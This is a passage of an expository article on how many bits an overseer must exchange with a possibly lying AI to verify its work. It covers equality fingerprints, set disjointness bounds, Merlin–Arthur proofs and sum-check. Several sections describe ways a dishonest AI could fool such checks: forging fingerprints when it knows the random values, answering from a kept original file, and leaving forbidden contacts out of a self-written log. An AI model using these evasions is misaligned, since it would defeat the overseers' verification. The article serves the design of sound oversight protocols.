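# How many bits must pass between an overseer and an AI to verify its work

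## What is being counted, and between whom?

Communication complexity is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits two or more parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds only part of the data. A neighbouring field, the theory of interactive proofs, studies how a weak party can check the claim of a stronger party that may be lying. Researchers now apply both fields to a newer problem. AI systems give people conclusions they could not have reached alone, and somebody with limited time has to decide whether to accept them.

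Suppose that a company keeps a record of 2^20 bits, which is about a million bits, or some fifty pages of plain text. An AI reads the record and reports that the company has complied with a regulation. The person who receives the report wants to accept or reject it without redoing the work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same situation, in which a language model reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs one bit, yes or no, for each law that the company may have broken. A human expert could check those bits by reading everything, but that is a lot of work for a single training example.

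### What a check has to guarantee

The overseer is the party that must decide. Mathematicians call it the "verifier", and researchers who study debates between AIs call it the "judge". The AI is the prover, the stronger party, which tries to convince the overseer and may lie. A protocol is a set of rules, known to both sides beforehand, for who sends which message when and how the overseer decides at the end.

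Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definition. Both parties know the input, x. In each round the overseer sends a message and the prover replies. Every message may depend on x and on all earlier messages, and the overseer's messages may also depend on random bits, r, which work like private coin flips. The messages together form the transcript. The overseer looks at x, the transcript and r, and then accepts or rejects. A proof system must meet two conditions:

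- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is an honest prover strategy that makes the overseer accept with probability 1. (Many protocols settle for "with high probability".)
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover strategy makes the overseer accept with probability greater than δ.

The only source of chance here is r. Soundness must therefore hold for each false claim separately, which makes it much stronger than a good average score. A checker that is right 99 per cent of the time on a test set may still accept one family of false claims every time, and a cheating prover will look for that family. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) raises this objection to using language models as checkers. These models favour answers because of their position, their length or because the model wrote them, and a prover could exploit any of these biases.

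When δ is one half, the overseer can make errors much less likely by running the protocol σ times with fresh coin flips and accepting only if every run ends in acceptance. A false claim is then accepted with probability at most 2^-σ, which is less than one in a million for σ = 20 and less than one in a trillion for σ = 40. Chen and colleagues note that the runs can happen in parallel, so the number of rounds stays the same while the communication and the running times grow by a factor of σ.

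Repeating a check requires little communication only when a single run has a fair chance of catching a lie. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against J requirements. If the schedule contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes it with probability at least 1/J, and possibly no higher. Similarly, an AI might claim that no entry in the company's record breaks the rules when exactly one does. If the record has 1,024 entries of 1,024 bits each, an overseer who inspects k random entries finds the breach with probability k/1,024, so an even chance of finding it requires reading half the record. Much of the work in designing proof systems goes into rewriting a claim so that a lie in one place causes errors almost everywhere.

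Human overseers are also limited by their own mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the overseer rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check makes both false and true claims more likely to be rejected. A person who does each check correctly 99 per cent of the time will accept a true claim after twenty checks only about 82 per cent of the time. The standard remedy is to allow a few failures and accept any claim that passes more than a set number of checks. This works as long as true claims pass a single check noticeably more often than false ones do.

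### Five costs

"How many bits does the check need?" can mean several things, and protocols that look excellent on one measure can be poor on another.

- Total communication is the number of bits that the parties send, in both directions.
- The bits sent by the AI are only the prover's share of that total.
- The bits read are those that the overseer actually inspects, whether in the transcript or in the record itself.
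- A judgement query is one question put to a human, an experiment or a database, where no one can derive the answer by calculation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) writes human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 for each question.
- A round is one message from the overseer and one reply from the prover.

Guan and colleagues count proof length, bits read, rounds and oracle calls separately. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only what the judge inspects and put no bound on the length of the transcript, reasoning that human time is usually among the most expensive resources. It also matters who the overseer is. Chen and colleagues have an efficient algorithm run the check and occasionally consult a human, whose answers define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues make the human the overseer, and the human's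 answers can be wrong.

A small example separates all five. Let the overseer hold the record of 1,024 entries, and let a human expert be able to say of any single entry whether it breaks the rules. The AI claims that at most 5 per cent of the entries do. The overseer wants to accept if that is true and to reject, with high probability, if the real figure is above 15 per cent. (For figures in between, there is no guarantee either way.)

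For each entry, the AI writes a one-bit verdict and a 1,023-bit reason to help the expert. The overseer reads all the verdicts, confirms that the AI reported a breach in no more than 5 per cent of entries, picks 66 entries at random and has the expert judge those. If more than 15 per cent of the entries are breaches, more than a tenth of the AI's verdicts are wrong, and the probability that none of the 66 sampled entries has a wrong verdict is at most 0.9^66, or less than one in a thousand.

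The AI can send all its reasons at once. Or it can send only the verdicts, wait for the overseer to name the 66 entries (at 10 bits each), and then send the reasons for those.

| Cost | All reasons at once | Reasons on request |
|---|---|---|
| Total communication | 1,048,576 bits | 69,202 bits |
| Bits sent by the AI | 1,048,576 | 68,542 |
| Bits the overseer reads | 136,126 | 136,126 |
| Judgement queries | 66 | 66 |
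| Rounds | 1 | 2 |

One more round cuts the communication by a factor of fifteen but doesn't reduce the overseer's work. When the AI gives reasons on request, the overseer reads more bits than the parties send, because about half of the reading is in the record, which is never sent. The AI has to commit to its verdicts before it learns which entries the overseer will inspect, since otherwise it could tell the truth about those 66 and lie about the rest.

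### Yao's model and where it stops

*Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) began the study of how much communication a computation needs. One person knows a number i, another knows a number j, and they want to "determine cooperatively" the value of f(i, j), which is either 0 or 1. They take turns sending bits, and Yao asked for the fewest bits they must exchange. If f gives the parity of i + j, one bit is enough, because the first person can say whether i is odd and the second can then work out f.

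Razborov's survey *Communication Complexity* measures a protocol by the number of bits exchanged on the worst possible input. The communication complexity of a function f is the smallest such number among protocols that are right on every input. A trivial protocol always exists, in which one player sends everything and the other returns the answer. For a record of 2^20 bits, that takes 2^20 + 1 bits. Some functions need far fewer. To find out whether x + y is divisible by 2010, one player sends the remainder of x after division by 2010, which takes 11 bits, and the other replies with the answer, for a total of 12 bits however large x and y are.

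Complexity theorists rarely care whether such a constant is 12 or 15, and their notation hides it. A protocol uses O(g(n)) bits if, for inputs of size n, it uses at most some fixed multiple of g(n) bits, and Ω(g(n)) bits if it uses at least some fixed multiple of g(n). The 12-bit protocol uses O(1) bits. A bound of O(log n) grows with the logarithm of the input size. Logarithms here are to base 2, so log n is 20 for the company's record. The notation describes only how the number of bits grows, so O(log n) could mean 20 bits or 20,000 for that record.

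Yao's model leaves out two features of oversight, distrust and limited ability. Razborov assumes "complete mutual trust" between the players, traditionally called Alice and Bob, and notes that they are usually renamed Arthur and Merlin when they stop believing each other. In *Complexity classes in communication complexity theory*, Babai, Frankl and Simon (1986) describe both players as knowing f completely and having unlimited computing power, with each lacking only the other's half of the input.

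This model gives absurd answers when applied to the company's record. If only the AI holds the record, one bit is enough, because the AI can compute the answer and send it. If both hold the record, no bits are needed, because the overseer can compute the answer alone. But the overseer can't rely on one bit from a prover that may be lying, and an overseer who can do the whole computation doesn't need the AI. A soundness condition deals with the lying. The overseer's limits have to be modeled separately, and there are two ways to do that.

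### Missing data or missing computing power

An overseer may have only a summary of the record the AI holds, or an older copy that may differ. Lower bounds in this setting come from comparing the number of possible transcripts with the number of possible inputs, so they hold regardless of computing speed and need no unproved assumption. Babai and colleagues call a protocol efficient if the number of bits exchanged is polylogarithmic, meaning at most (log n)^c for some constant c. For the company's million-bit record, that is about 20, 400 or 8,000 bits when c is 1, 2 or 3.

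Or the overseer may have the whole record and lack the computing power to draw the conclusion from it. "Efficient" then usually means polynomial time, at most n^c steps for some constant c, and the standard way to grade questions is by complexity class:

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A filled-in sudoku is such a proof.
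- coNP contains those where every "no" has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a board game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves is an example.

Different theorems apply in the two settings, and the difference is sharpest for P and NP. If P equalled NP, an overseer could efficiently find every short proof that he could efficiently check, so he would not need a prover to supply it. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they do at 96 per cent in late November, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. He had earlier lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent, when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow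 algorithms for the hardest NP problems must be. So a claim that an overseer with all the data needs the AI often rests on a widely shared but unproven belief. Babai and colleagues define communication versions of P and NP that count bits exchanged instead of running time, and the counterpart of P ≠ NP for these classes is a theorem with a comparatively easy proof.

In an intermediate case, close to the position of a busy human, the overseer can look up any bit of the record but has no time to read all of it. For this case Chen and colleagues use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the overseer runs in less time than it takes to read the input. This gives a weaker form of soundness. The overseer only has to reject records that differ from every acceptable record in at least a fraction ε of their positions, and may be fooled by one that is nearly acceptable. The gap between 5 and 15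 per cent in the example above relaxes the requirement in a similar way. Without that gap, a single hidden breach would force the overseer to read almost everything.

### How the theory reached AI

Researchers in AI safety call the practical problem scalable oversight. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and describes it as the question of how to supervise AI systems whose abilities may exceed what human evaluators can assess. Sometimes the AI's work is too subtle for any person to judge unaided. In a more ordinary case, a person could understand each thing the AI does given enough time, but the AI does so much that nobody can pay for all the hours needed. Counting bits and queries bears directly on this second case, where the only difficulty is how much work checking takes.

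*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) brought complexity theory into the subject with an analogy. It replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and asked which questions an AI trained on H's verdicts could learn to answer. If H answers the questions itself and the AI imitates it, the AI can learn to answer questions in P. If the AI proposes an answer and H only checks it, as when a person who cannot do a backflip judges whether a robot has done one, the class grows to NP. Some answers have flaws too subtle for H to find. A second AI can point them out, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so on. The limit of this sequence is a debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before H. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE.

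Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". They do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, and human judges are not polynomial-time algorithms. Still, the analogy suggests that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what the AI can learn to answer correctly.

The same paper also considers questions that come with more data than any person can look at, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. Irving and colleagues let the AIs reveal small pieces of this data as they argue, provided the pieces are genuine. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

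## How many bits does it take to compare data the overseer cannot see in full?

An overseer who has had some contact with the data can test the AI's version of it. Suppose the overseer kept a copy of the company's million-bit record from last month, and the AI now works from the version on the company's server. Before relying on the AI's conclusions, the overseer wants to know whether the two versions are the same. Complexity theorists call this the equality problem. One party holds an n-bit string x, the other an n-bit string y, and the answer is 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise. For now, both parties are honest, as in Yao's model.

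### Certainty costs n + 1 bits

If neither party uses randomness and the answer must always be right, any protocol for equality needs at least n + 1 bits, the same number as the trivial protocol in which the AI sends all of x.

The proof uses the 2^n cases in which the strings match. Suppose two of these cases, (x, x) and (y, y), lead to the same conversation. If the AI instead holds x and the overseer holds y, the AI's first bit is the same as in the case (x, x), because it depends only on x. The overseer would have received the same bit in the case (y, y), so it replies as in that case. Continuing bit by bit, the two parties reproduce the shared conversation and wrongly answer "same". Each of the 2^n matching cases therefore needs its own conversation, and at least one more conversation must end in "different". A protocol that never exceeds n bits has at most 2^n possible conversations,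 so it cannot be correct for every pair of strings.

The matching pairs form a fooling set. *Communication Complexity of Equality and Error-Correcting Codes*, by Jacobs, Jeang and colleagues, defines this as a set of input pairs that all have the same answer, where combining the first half of one pair with the second half of another gives a different answer in at least one of the two possible ways. Without randomness, any function with a fooling set of size s needs at least log s bits. *CommunicationComplexity.Functions.Equality*, part of a library for the proof checker Lean, contains a computer-checked proof of the n + 1 bound for equality.

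### Fingerprints

An overseer who tolerates a small chance of error can get by with 62 bits instead of a million. Comparing the strings at one random position would almost always miss a single difference, so the parties first have to spread it out, and polynomials do this well:

1. The parties agree on a prime p much larger than n, here 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. From now on they keep only remainders after division by p.
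2. Each party reads its string as the coefficients of a polynomial. The AI's bits give X(t) = x₀ + x₁t + x₂t² + … + xₙ₋₁tⁿ⁻¹, and the overseer forms Y(t) in the same way.
3. The overseer picks a random number r between 0 and p − 1 and sends it, which takes 31 bits.
4. The AI computes X(r) and sends the result, which takes another 31 bits.
5. The overseer accepts if X(r) = Y(r) and rejects otherwise.

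Matching strings always pass. If the strings differ, X − Y is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so it has at most n − 1 roots. Differing strings therefore pass for at most 1,048,575 of the 2,147,483,647 possible values of r, which puts the probability of error below 1 in 2,048. Checking a second random point raises the total communication to 124 bits and lowers the probability of error to below 1 in 4 million.

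A small example shows how polynomials spread out the differences between two strings. The strings 1011 and 1101 agree in two of their four positions. With p = 11, their polynomials are 1 + t² + t³ and 1 + t + t³, which agree at t = 0 and t = 1 and differ at the other nine points. Listing a polynomial's values at every point encodes the string with a Reed–Solomon code, one of the error-correcting codes that engineers use to recover damaged data. Error-correcting codes yield randomized protocols for equality, and Jacobs and colleagues proved that every randomized protocol for equality also yields an error-correcting code with equivalent parameters.

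*Randomized Communication, Newman's Theorem* (Bun, 2019) describes another fingerprint, which treats the whole n-bit record as one number. The AI picks a random prime from the first n² primes and sends it with the remainder when its number is divided by that prime. Two different records give the same remainder only if the prime divides their difference. That difference is less than 2^n, so it has at most n distinct prime factors, and the chance of error is at most n/n², or 1/n. For the company's record, this takes about 90 bits, with a chance of error below one in a million.

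A record fails all these tests if one timestamp has changed. If small differences don't matter, the overseer can estimate what fraction of positions differ by comparing a random sample of them. Bun shows that the sample size depends only on the accuracy wanted, not on the record's length. Comparing about 1,060 positions gives an estimate within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. Without randomness, even a rough estimate requires on the order of n bits.

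### Shared coins and Newman's theorem

Half of the 62 bits only tell the AI which point the overseer chose. With public randomness, where both parties see the same coin flips, they can save more than that half. In the standard protocol, the coins mark each position of the string with probability one half. Each party counts the ones at the marked positions in its own string. The AI then sends one bit for whether its count is odd or even, and the overseer compares that bit with the parity of its own count. If the strings differ at position i, exactly one of the two choices for i, marked or unmarked, makes the parities disagree, however the coins fall elsewhere. The test therefore catches the difference with probability exactly one half.

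Each additional bit, using fresh random coin flips, halves the probability of error. Eleven bits reduce it to 1 in 2,048, whether the record has a thousand bits or a trillion. Jacobs and colleagues show that no protocol can do much better, because an error probability of ε requires on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

Eleven markings of a million-bit record use 11.5 million shared coin flips. Newman (1995), in *Private vs. Common Random bits in Communication Complexity*, proved that the parties can use private coin flips instead. In Bun's version of the theorem, any public-coin protocol with error ε has a private-coin counterpart with error at most ε + δ that sends only O(log n + log(1/δ)) more bits.

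The protocol's designer can draw a long list of random strings once and write it into the rules. For any one pair of inputs, the list will very probably contain about the same share of misleading strings as the full set of possible coin flips, and the probability that it doesn't falls exponentially with the list's length. There are 2^(2n) pairs of inputs, but with on the order of n/δ² strings, the probability that the list fails for even one pair is below 1, so some list works for all of them. One party then picks an entry at random and sends its number, and both use that entry as their shared coins.

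Jacobs and colleagues use a sharper version of Newman's argument, in which a list of about 26 billion strings is enough for the company's record at an error of 1 in 2,048. Sending an entry's number takes 35 bits and the test takes 12, for a total of 47. The 62-bit polynomial test is still the better choice, because Newman's argument proves that a good list exists without identifying one, and each entry would be about 12 million bits long.

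Private-coin protocols for equality cannot avoid the extra log n bits. Bun shows how to convert any private-coin protocol of c bits into a deterministic one of roughly c · 2^c bits. Since a deterministic protocol for equality needs n + 1 bits, c must be at least on the order of log n.

### Where randomness does not help

Suppose an AI could contact any of 2^20 network addresses. The AI has a log of the addresses it contacted, the overseer has a confidential list of forbidden addresses, and the overseer wants to know whether any address is on both. Each party can write its list as a string of n = 2^20 bits, with a 1 for every address on the list. The question is then whether both strings have a 1 in the same position. This is called the set disjointness problem, because the answer is "no" exactly when the two sets are disjoint.

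Babai and colleagues proved in 1986 that disjointness requires on the order of √n bits even with randomness. In 1992 Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and then Razborov, raised the bound to Ω(n), so sending the whole list is optimal up to a constant factor. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) recommends this theorem to readers who will remember only one result from the field. According to a version in *Are We Still Missing an Item?* (2024), even a protocol that is right with probability only ½ + ε needs Ω(εn) bits, so 51 per cent accuracy still requires a fixed fraction of n. Braverman, Garg and colleagues determined the exact constant for errors close to zero in *From Information to Exact Communication* (2012). *Information complexity of the AND function in the two-Party, and multiparty settings* (2017) gives it as about 0.4827, or about 506,000 bits for 2^20 addresses.

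Checking for an overlap involves n small questions, one for each position, but that alone doesn't explain why it takes so many bits. The lists overlap if both have a 1 at position 1, or both have a 1 at position 2, and so on. *Set Disjointness II*, a lecture from the University of Waterloo, gives the example of checking whether any position has a 1 in *either* list. This also involves a question for each position, but it takes only two bits, because each party only needs to report whether its own list contains a 1.

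The reasoning is right for disjointness, and Bun (2019), in *Disjointness Lower Bound*, gives a short proof by measuring information. At each position, a coin toss chooses one party, whose bit is set to 0, and the other party's bit is set at random, so the two lists never overlap. The conversation carries some information about each position, and because the positions are independent once the coin tosses are known, these amounts add up to no more than the length of the conversation.

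If some position contributed almost no information, the conversation would look nearly the same, statistically, whether the two bits there were 00, 01 or 10. A randomized version of the crossing argument from the equality proof shows that if conversations look alike for 01 and 10, they also look alike for 00 and 11. But changing one position to 11 makes the lists overlap, and a correct protocol has to detect that. Each position must therefore account for at least ¼(1 − 2√ε) bits, where ε is the error. At an error of 1 per cent, that is a fifth of a bit per position, or about 210,000 bits in all.

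The bound is for the worst case. If the log and the forbidden list are statistically independent, a protocol can be right on most pairs with far less communication. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (Hunter, Milojević and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that O(√(n log(1/ε))) bits are enough with error probability ε. Large independent sets almost certainly overlap, so the uncertain cases involve fairly small ones. But an overseer can't count on independence, because an AI that avoids forbidden addresses produces a log that depends on the list.

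Short lists are the more useful exception. Håstad and Wigderson showed in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (2007) that checking whether two lists of k entries each overlap takes only O(k) bits, however many possible addresses there are. In a protocol based on the sketch in *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), public coins supply a long series of random sets of addresses. The AI announces the number of the first set that contains its whole log. Each set does so with probability 2^-k, so this number is about k bits long. The overseer can then cross off every forbidden address outside the announced set, which is about half of them if the lists don't overlap. The roles then swap, and each round takes fewer bits because the lists are shorter. Addresses on both lists are never crossed off, so if the lists stop shrinking, they probably overlap.

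The linear bound also implies that a monitor needs a minimum amount of memory. Suppose a monitoring program reads a stream of up to 2n numbers once and detects whether any number occurs twice. The AI could run the program on its log and send the contents of its memory to the overseer, who would then continue the run on the forbidden list. A repeated number would mean a forbidden contact, so the program needs Ω(n) bits of memory. *Set Disjointness*, another of the Waterloo lectures, uses this argument for a closely related task. All of these bounds assume that nobody sees both lists. A prover who sees both can reduce the number of bits they must exchange.

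### If the AI lies about its own data

Dishonesty doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to test disjointness, so the lower bound still holds. But the equality tests are reliable only if the AI computes its fingerprint from the string it claims to hold.

Suppose the company's server holds a doctored record and the AI has kept a copy of the original. Each time the overseer sends r, the AI computes the fingerprint of the original and is certain to pass. The right answer shows only that the AI could work out Y(r), not which file is on the server or which version the AI used for its conclusions. Even an AI that lacks the original may have better odds than 1 in 2,048. If it is unsure about only one bit of the overseer's copy, it can guess that bit and pass half the time. And if the overseer sends Y(r) and asks whether it matches, the AI can say yes whether or not it does.

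The guarantee holds again if the record is fixed before anyone chooses r and the fingerprint is computed from that record. To ensure this, a trusted party can read the file, for example through a small program that the overseer runs on the server. Or the AI can deposit the file with a third party, who can check the fingerprint later.

Anyone who knows the random choice in advance can easily forge these fingerprints. In the version with remainders, an AI that knows the prime can treat the record as a number and add the prime to get a different record with the same remainder. Public coins are therefore safe only if they appear after the data are fixed, and every new version of the record needs fresh coins.

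For disjointness, an AI that writes its own log can leave out the forbidden contacts, and the overseer will then find no overlap even after reading the entire log. A network gateway outside the AI's control could instead update a fingerprint as each contact passes through, storing only the fingerprint and a secret r, 62 bits in total. If the AI later hands over a million-bit log with an entry missing, it escapes detection with probability below 1 in 2,048.

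## How much do a written proof and a conversation save?

Testing whether two lists overlap takes far fewer bits when one party sees both lists, even if nobody trusts that party. Suppose two members of the overseer's staff split the evidence. Alice holds the gateway's log of which addresses the AI has contacted, out of 2^20 possible ones, and Bob holds the list of forbidden addresses. They trust each other, but without help they would have to exchange about half a million bits to rule out an overlap with near certainty. The AI has seen both lists and wants to convince them that the lists don't overlap.

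The opposite claim, that some address is on both lists, has a very short proof. The AI can name the address in 20 bits, and Alice and Bob can confirm it with one bit each. But no single address can prove that the lists are disjoint, so the AI has to summarise all million positions in a form that Alice and Bob can test.

### One written proof

Babai, Frankl and Simon defined this setting in 1986 and called it Merlin–Arthur communication. Merlin, here the AI, sends one message. Alice and Bob, who together play Arthur, then check it by talking to each other, using random bits that Merlin could not know when he wrote it. *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2018) separately counts the length of Merlin's message, called the help cost, and the number of bits that Alice and Bob exchange, called the verification cost.

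In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson found a protocol for disjointness in which both costs are close to √n. For n = 2^20, with all arithmetic done on remainders after division by the prime p = 2^31 − 1, it works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob each write their million bits into a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, with the columns numbered from 0 to 1,023.
2. Each of them turns every row into a polynomial. For row j, Alice takes the only polynomial Aⱼ(t) of degree at most 1,023 that equals her bit in column t for t = 0, 1, …, 1,023. Bob does the same to get Bⱼ(t).
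3. The AI computes S(t), the sum of Aⱼ(t)·Bⱼ(t) over all 1,024 rows, and sends its coefficients. The degree of S is at most 2,046, so there are 2,047 coefficients of 31 bits each.
4. Alice adds up the values at t = 0, …, 1,023 of the polynomial she has received. In each column, S(t) counts the rows where both lists have a 1, so the total should be the number of forbidden contacts. She rejects unless it is 0.
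5. Bob picks a random number r between 0 and p − 1. He sends r to Alice, along with the values of his 1,024 polynomials at r.
6. Alice works out her own 1,024 values at r, multiplies each by Bob's, adds up the products and accepts if the result matches the AI's polynomial at r.

If the lists overlap, the true S has a non-zero total, so the AI must send a different polynomial to pass step 4. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2,046 agree at no more than 2,046 points, and the AI sent its polynomial before Bob picked r. The false polynomial therefore goes undetected with probability below one in a million. The help takes 63,457 bits and the verification takes 31,775, for a total of 95,232, less than a fifth of what Alice and Bob would need without the AI.

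Bob's r will almost certainly lie outside the grid, and the protocol depends on that. If he picked one of the 1,024 real columns, he would miss a single overlap 1,023 times out of 1,024. The polynomials make that overlap affect nearly all of the two billion other points, just as they spread out differences in the equality test. Alice can also use the same proof to find the exact number of overlaps, a problem known as inner product, by reading off the total instead of requiring it to be 0.

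### Longer proofs and shorter checks

The grid doesn't have to be square. With more columns and fewer rows, the AI's polynomial is longer, but Bob sends fewer values.

| Rows × columns | Help cost | Verification cost | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 × 128 | 7,905 | 253,983 | 261,888 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,457 | 31,775 | 95,232 |
| 64 × 16,384 | 1,015,777 | 2,015 | 1,017,792 |

Apart from logarithmic factors, the length of the proof times the length of Bob's message stays near n in every row. No protocol can do much better in this online version, where Bob sends one message without seeing the proof and Alice decides. Suppose the proof has h bits and Bob's message has v bits. Bob could send on the order of h independent copies of his message, which would push the chance of error for any given proof well below 2^-h. Alice could then try all 2^h possible proofs herself, without the AI,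 and conclude that the lists are disjoint if any of them passed. This would settle disjointness with about h·v bits and no prover. Since that task requires at least on the order of n bits, h·v must be at least that large.

If Alice and Bob both see the proof and discuss it, this argument fails, because their messages depend on which proof they are discussing. Klauck, in *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity* (2003), nevertheless proved that the proof and conversation together take at least on the order of √n bits for disjointness. *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026), which adapts Klauck's argument to another function, describes its two main steps. With a proof of a bits and a check of q bits, Alice and Bob first repeat the check on the same proof until a false claim passes with probability far below 2^-a, which takes about a·q bits. There are only about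 2^a possible proofs, so at least one of them must work for a share of about 2^-a of all disjoint pairs. If the rules fix that proof in advance, the AI has nothing to send, and Alice and Bob have an ordinary protocol that accepts a small share of the disjoint pairs and a far smaller share of the overlapping ones. By a theorem of Razborov's, even such a protocol takes on the order of n bits, so a·q is at least about n and a + q is at least about √n.

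Two parties can decide the function in the 2026 paper by exchanging only about (log N)³ quantum bits. With a written proof and ordinary bits, they need at least about N^(1/12) bits. This lower bound is exponentially larger as N grows, but it is only about 3 bits when N is a million.

Aaronson and Wigderson's protocol shows that Klauck's √n lower bound is right up to a logarithmic factor. In the online version, some functions must need on the order of n bits, because there are far more functions than short protocols. Yet nobody had been able to name one that needs more than the order of √n, a problem that Ghosh and Shah (2024) describe as longstanding in *New Lower Bounds in Merlin-Arthur Communication and Graph Streaming Verification*. The 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed on October 7 do not include a solution to this problem.

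### When the AI's help is not worth having

Ghosh and Shah asked how long a proof must be before it saves Alice and Bob any communication. For disjointness, a proof slightly longer than log n bits is enough to reduce the communication needed for verification below the order of n. But they also found problems where a proof must be extremely long before it helps.

In Ghosh and Shah's Equals-Index problem, Alice holds p files of q bits each. Bob holds one file and a number j, and wants to know whether his file is identical to Alice's file j. Alice doesn't know j, so without an AI she sends a short fingerprint of every file, on the order of p + log q bits in all. Ghosh and Shah proved that a proof can bring Alice's message below the order of p only if the proof's length grows faster than q. Since q can be exponentially larger than p, the proof can add exponentially more bits than it removes from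 Alice's message. For 40 files of a trillion bits each, the fingerprints take a few hundred bits, and a proof that let Alice send far fewer would have to be on the scale of a whole file.

The bound follows from the product rule. Suppose Alice has a string of p·q bits and Bob wants to know one of them. The AI can send Bob the q-bit block that contains his bit, and Alice's p fingerprints let him check that the block is genuine. This takes about q bits of help and about p bits of verification, so their product is about p·q, the least that the rule allows. If about q more bits of help could make the fingerprints substantially shorter, the product would fall below that minimum.

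Earlier lower bounds on the length of a useful proof never exceeded about √N for inputs of N bits. Ghosh and Shah reach N/log N with Equals-Index. Their result rules out the idea that an all-knowing assistant can always take over part of the checking with a reasonably short proof. It does not solve the older puzzle, because all these problems need little communication even without a proof.

### One overseer with little memory

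The grid protocol also works for a single overseer who reads both lists once and can't store them. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe a company that processes billions of transactions a day, hands them to a cloud service and wants proof that the service's answers are correct. In their annotated data streams model, the overseer sees the data one item at a time, and the prover adds notes. The bits needed for verification are now the bits the overseer must keep in memory.

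Here the overseer picks r in secret before the data arrive and keeps one running total for each row of each list. As each address arrives, he adds its contribution to its row's total, which builds up the value of that row's polynomial at r. After both lists, he holds the 2,048 values that Alice and Bob would have computed, which take about 63,500 bits of memory. The AI then sends S, and he checks it as before. Without the AI, he would need on the order of n bits of memory.

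Real address spaces are much larger than 2^20. IPv6, the current internet standard, allows 2^128 addresses, and the square root of that is still 2^64. A log contains only a tiny fraction of them, so Chakrabarti and colleagues designed schemes in which the sizes of the proof and the overseer's memory depend mainly on m, the number of addresses that actually occur. The AI proposes a rule that maps the huge space onto a small one, and the overseer runs a grid-like check there. He also has to test the rule, because a dishonest AI could choose one that distorts the answer. For disjointness, the proof and the memory can each be about m^(2/3) bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 10,000 bits when m is a million.

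*Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (Thaler, 2014) shows that a proof can save an overseer a lot of memory on one question about a network of n accounts, but little on another unless the proof is long. The first question is how many triangles the network contains, where a triangle is a set of three accounts that are all linked to one another. An overseer working alone needs on the order of n² bits of memory to count them. With a prover, the proof and the memory each take only about n log n bits. The second question is whether the network is connected, when each item in the stream switches one link on or off. An overseer working alone can answer this with about n bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. Thaler proved that the memory times the sum of n and the proof length must be at least about n². A proof of up to n bits therefore saves almost nothing, and cutting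 the memory to a tenth would take a proof of roughly 10n bits. He explains that a useful proof must at least specify which connected part of the network each account belongs to.

### Asking questions

A written proof has to work for every r that Bob might choose, so it contains a whole polynomial with 2,047 coefficients. If the AI can answer questions, it can give the same assurance in small pieces using the sum-check protocol, which Lund and colleagues published in 1992. Thaler notes that essentially all non-trivial protocols for checking streams use algebra related to sum-check, and the grid protocol amounts to a single round of it.

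Each of the 2^20 addresses has a label of 20 bits. Alice turns her list into a polynomial A(x₁, …, x₂₀) that has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals her bit at every label. She can build it one entry at a time. For every address on her list she adds a product of 20 factors, where the factor for position i is xᵢ if the label has a 1 there and 1 − xᵢ if it has a 0. Bob does the same to get B. The number of overlaps is the sum of g = A·B over all 2^20 labels, and the AI claims that this sum is K, which is 0 for disjoint lists. The protocol then removes one variable per round:

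1. The AI sends a polynomial g₁(X), which it says is the sum of g over all settings of x₂, …, x₂₀, with the first variable left open as X. The degree is at most 2, so three coefficients are enough.
2. The overseer checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = K, and rejects if not.
3. The overseer picks a random number r₁ and sends it. The AI now has to defend a smaller claim, that the sum of g over the other 19 variables is g₁(r₁) when x₁ = r₁.
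4. They repeat this for x₂, x₃ and so on. In round i, the AI sends gᵢ(X), the overseer checks that gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) equals the value carried over from the previous round, and then he sends rᵢ.
5. After round 20 no variables are left. Bob sends B(r₁, …, r₂₀), Alice multiplies it by A(r₁, …, r₂₀), and they accept if the product equals g₂₀(r₂₀).

A case with three variables is small enough to work by hand. Let Alice's list contain the labels 010, 101 and 110, and Bob's 011 and 101. The polynomials are

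A = y(1 − z) + x(1 − y)z and B = z(x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y).

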